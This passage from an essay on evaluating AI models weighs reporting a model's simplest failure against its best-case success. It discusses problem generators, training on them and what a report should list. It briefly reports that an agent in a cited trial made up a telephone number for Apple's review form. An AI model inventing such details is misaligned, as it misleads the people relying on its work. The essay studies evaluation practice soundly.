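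No list of the agent's simplest failures could have provided that warning. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try repeatedly, as long as a success is easy to recognise. If a model succeeds at a harmful task on 1% of attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A policy based only on the model's usual failures would badly underestimate the danger.

A model's best performance matters little to people who rely on every answer. If a model is right 99% of the time, someone who accepts 100 answers without checking them has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one wrong one.

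The need for best-case evidence is thus a decisive reason not to rank models by their simplest failure alone. It supports reporting both the simplest failure and the best-case result, since different readers need different ones. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success can be weak evidence of how a model will do on a typical attempt, and they recommend publishing pass@k or the success rate for a given budget alongside it.

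Their trial contains both kinds of evidence. The avoidable intervention happened because the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. The agent also made up a telephone number for Apple's review form. A score that recorded only that the app was published would show neither mistake, and anyone planning to leave such an agent unsupervised would want to know about both.

### Domains without a generator

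A generator needs a rule that computes the right answer. Such rules exist for arithmetic and logic, but not for giving tactful advice or judging whether a summary is fair. Marro and colleagues describe formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof, as "powerful but domain-limited", because it doesn't cover tasks with informal or incomplete requirements. They don't say this about problem generators, but most of them have the same limit.

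The proposal is less limited than the generators. Unpuzzles and the questions in Humanity's First Exam are simple problems that people wrote by hand, and a person can often recognise plainly bad advice without a formula for good advice. Outside formal domains, however, problems have no size setting, so one cannot find the point at which a model begins to fail.

Marro and colleagues mainly address a different problem, one that makes simple failures more valuable. They expect that people will eventually be unable to write questions that challenge the best models, check the answers, or tell a difficult question from a badly written one. They propose accepting an answer if no rival model can point out an error that holds up on review. People would judge only the disputed errors. In their trial, eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's.

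All of those difficulties arise with hard problems. As models improve, it may become impossible to identify with confidence the hardest problem a model can solve. A person will still be able to verify a simple failure easily, such as a miscount of how many times "the" occurs in a paragraph. The practical difficulty will be finding such a failure, since rarer failures take more tests to find.

### Training on the generator

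Developers also use problem generators to train models. Reasoning Gym, a library of generators released in 2025, supplies endless problems along with programs that check the answers. A model trained on these problems has practised the task, even though it can't have memorized the answers to a fresh test.

Faro and colleagues show how effective such practice can be, using five generators from Reasoning Gym, including one that asks for the exact probability of an outcome when rolling several dice with different numbers of sides. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the others. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, none does better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A fixed set of training problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

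Their method keeps changing the generator's settings so that the problems stay near the limit of what the model can do:

1. Start with combinations of settings spread across the whole range.
2. Generate problems from some of them and have the model attempt each problem several times.
3. Give each problem a score of 1 minus the share of right answers, or 0 if no attempt was right. With eight attempts, two right answers give 0.75, while eight right answers or none give 0.
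4. Use the settings with high scores more often.
5. Change one setting slightly from time to time, to find new problems just beyond the current ones.
6. Update the model and repeat.

Step 3 is to find the part of the failure curve where the model succeeds sometimes but not reliably. Researchers look for the same region to measure a model's limit, whereas this method uses it to move the limit.

Faro and colleagues tested the trained models on combinations of settings kept out of training. On the dice task, a small Qwen model trained with their method reached 71.8% accuracy after 500 updates. The best of the other training methods, most of which drew on a fixed range of settings, reached 33.3%. With their method, the model solved nearly all the easy and medium problems and 72.6% of the hard ones, while the other methods stayed below 5.5% on the hard ones. On a task of finding the largest island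 in a grid, their method raised another small model's accuracy to 73.7%, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative.

The model had seen neither the test problems nor their exact settings, so these gains must have come from learning something general about dice probabilities. But Faro and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of task, so their results don't show whether practice with dice also improves counting or logic.

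That matters for the proposal because a well-known generator is easy to train on. A developer could train a model on parity until it first failed at five hundred digits instead of five, without making it more reliable at anything else. The published simplest failure would then depend on which tasks the developer had trained the model on, and the model's true simplest failure would be on some task that nobody had yet turned into a generator.

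Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping some generators private, writing new ones regularly, and changing the form of a task while keeping its rule. If a model can find the parity of a string of 500 zeros and ones but fails at the same task with 10 coins described as heads or tails, it has learned to solve one form of the task rather than parity in general. Outsiders still usually can't tell whether a model was trained on problems from a public generator, because the training data is secret.

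### What a report should list

The simplest problem a model fails means little without the conditions of the test. The table gives those conditions for two failures: GPT-5.2's on parity, from Sato's experiment, and o1's on evaluating formulas, from the experiment by Malek and colleagues.

| Item | GPT-5.2 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Say whether a string has an even or odd number of ones | Choose the assignment that makes a formula true |
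| Size | 5 digits, after no errors on shorter strings | Depth 12, with 35% correct, after 73% at depth 8 |
| Threshold | A single wrong answer | 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score |
| Attempts | One per string, stopping at the first error | One at each of 60 formulas per depth |
| Tools and reasoning | No tools, reasoning off, a bare number as the answer | Reasoning on, no tools mentioned |
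| Human baseline | None | None |

Malek and colleagues give accuracies without setting a pass mark, so readers have to supply their own threshold for o1. The lack of a human baseline is a more serious gap, because it leaves open whether problems at depth 12 count as simple.

The hardest problem a model solves needs to be reported with the same details as the simplest one it fails, and tested under the same conditions. Marro and colleagues cite a score of 31.3% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That score isn't directly comparable with the parity failure, because GPT-5.2 Pro works through a problem at length, while the model that failed on 11000 had to answer at once.
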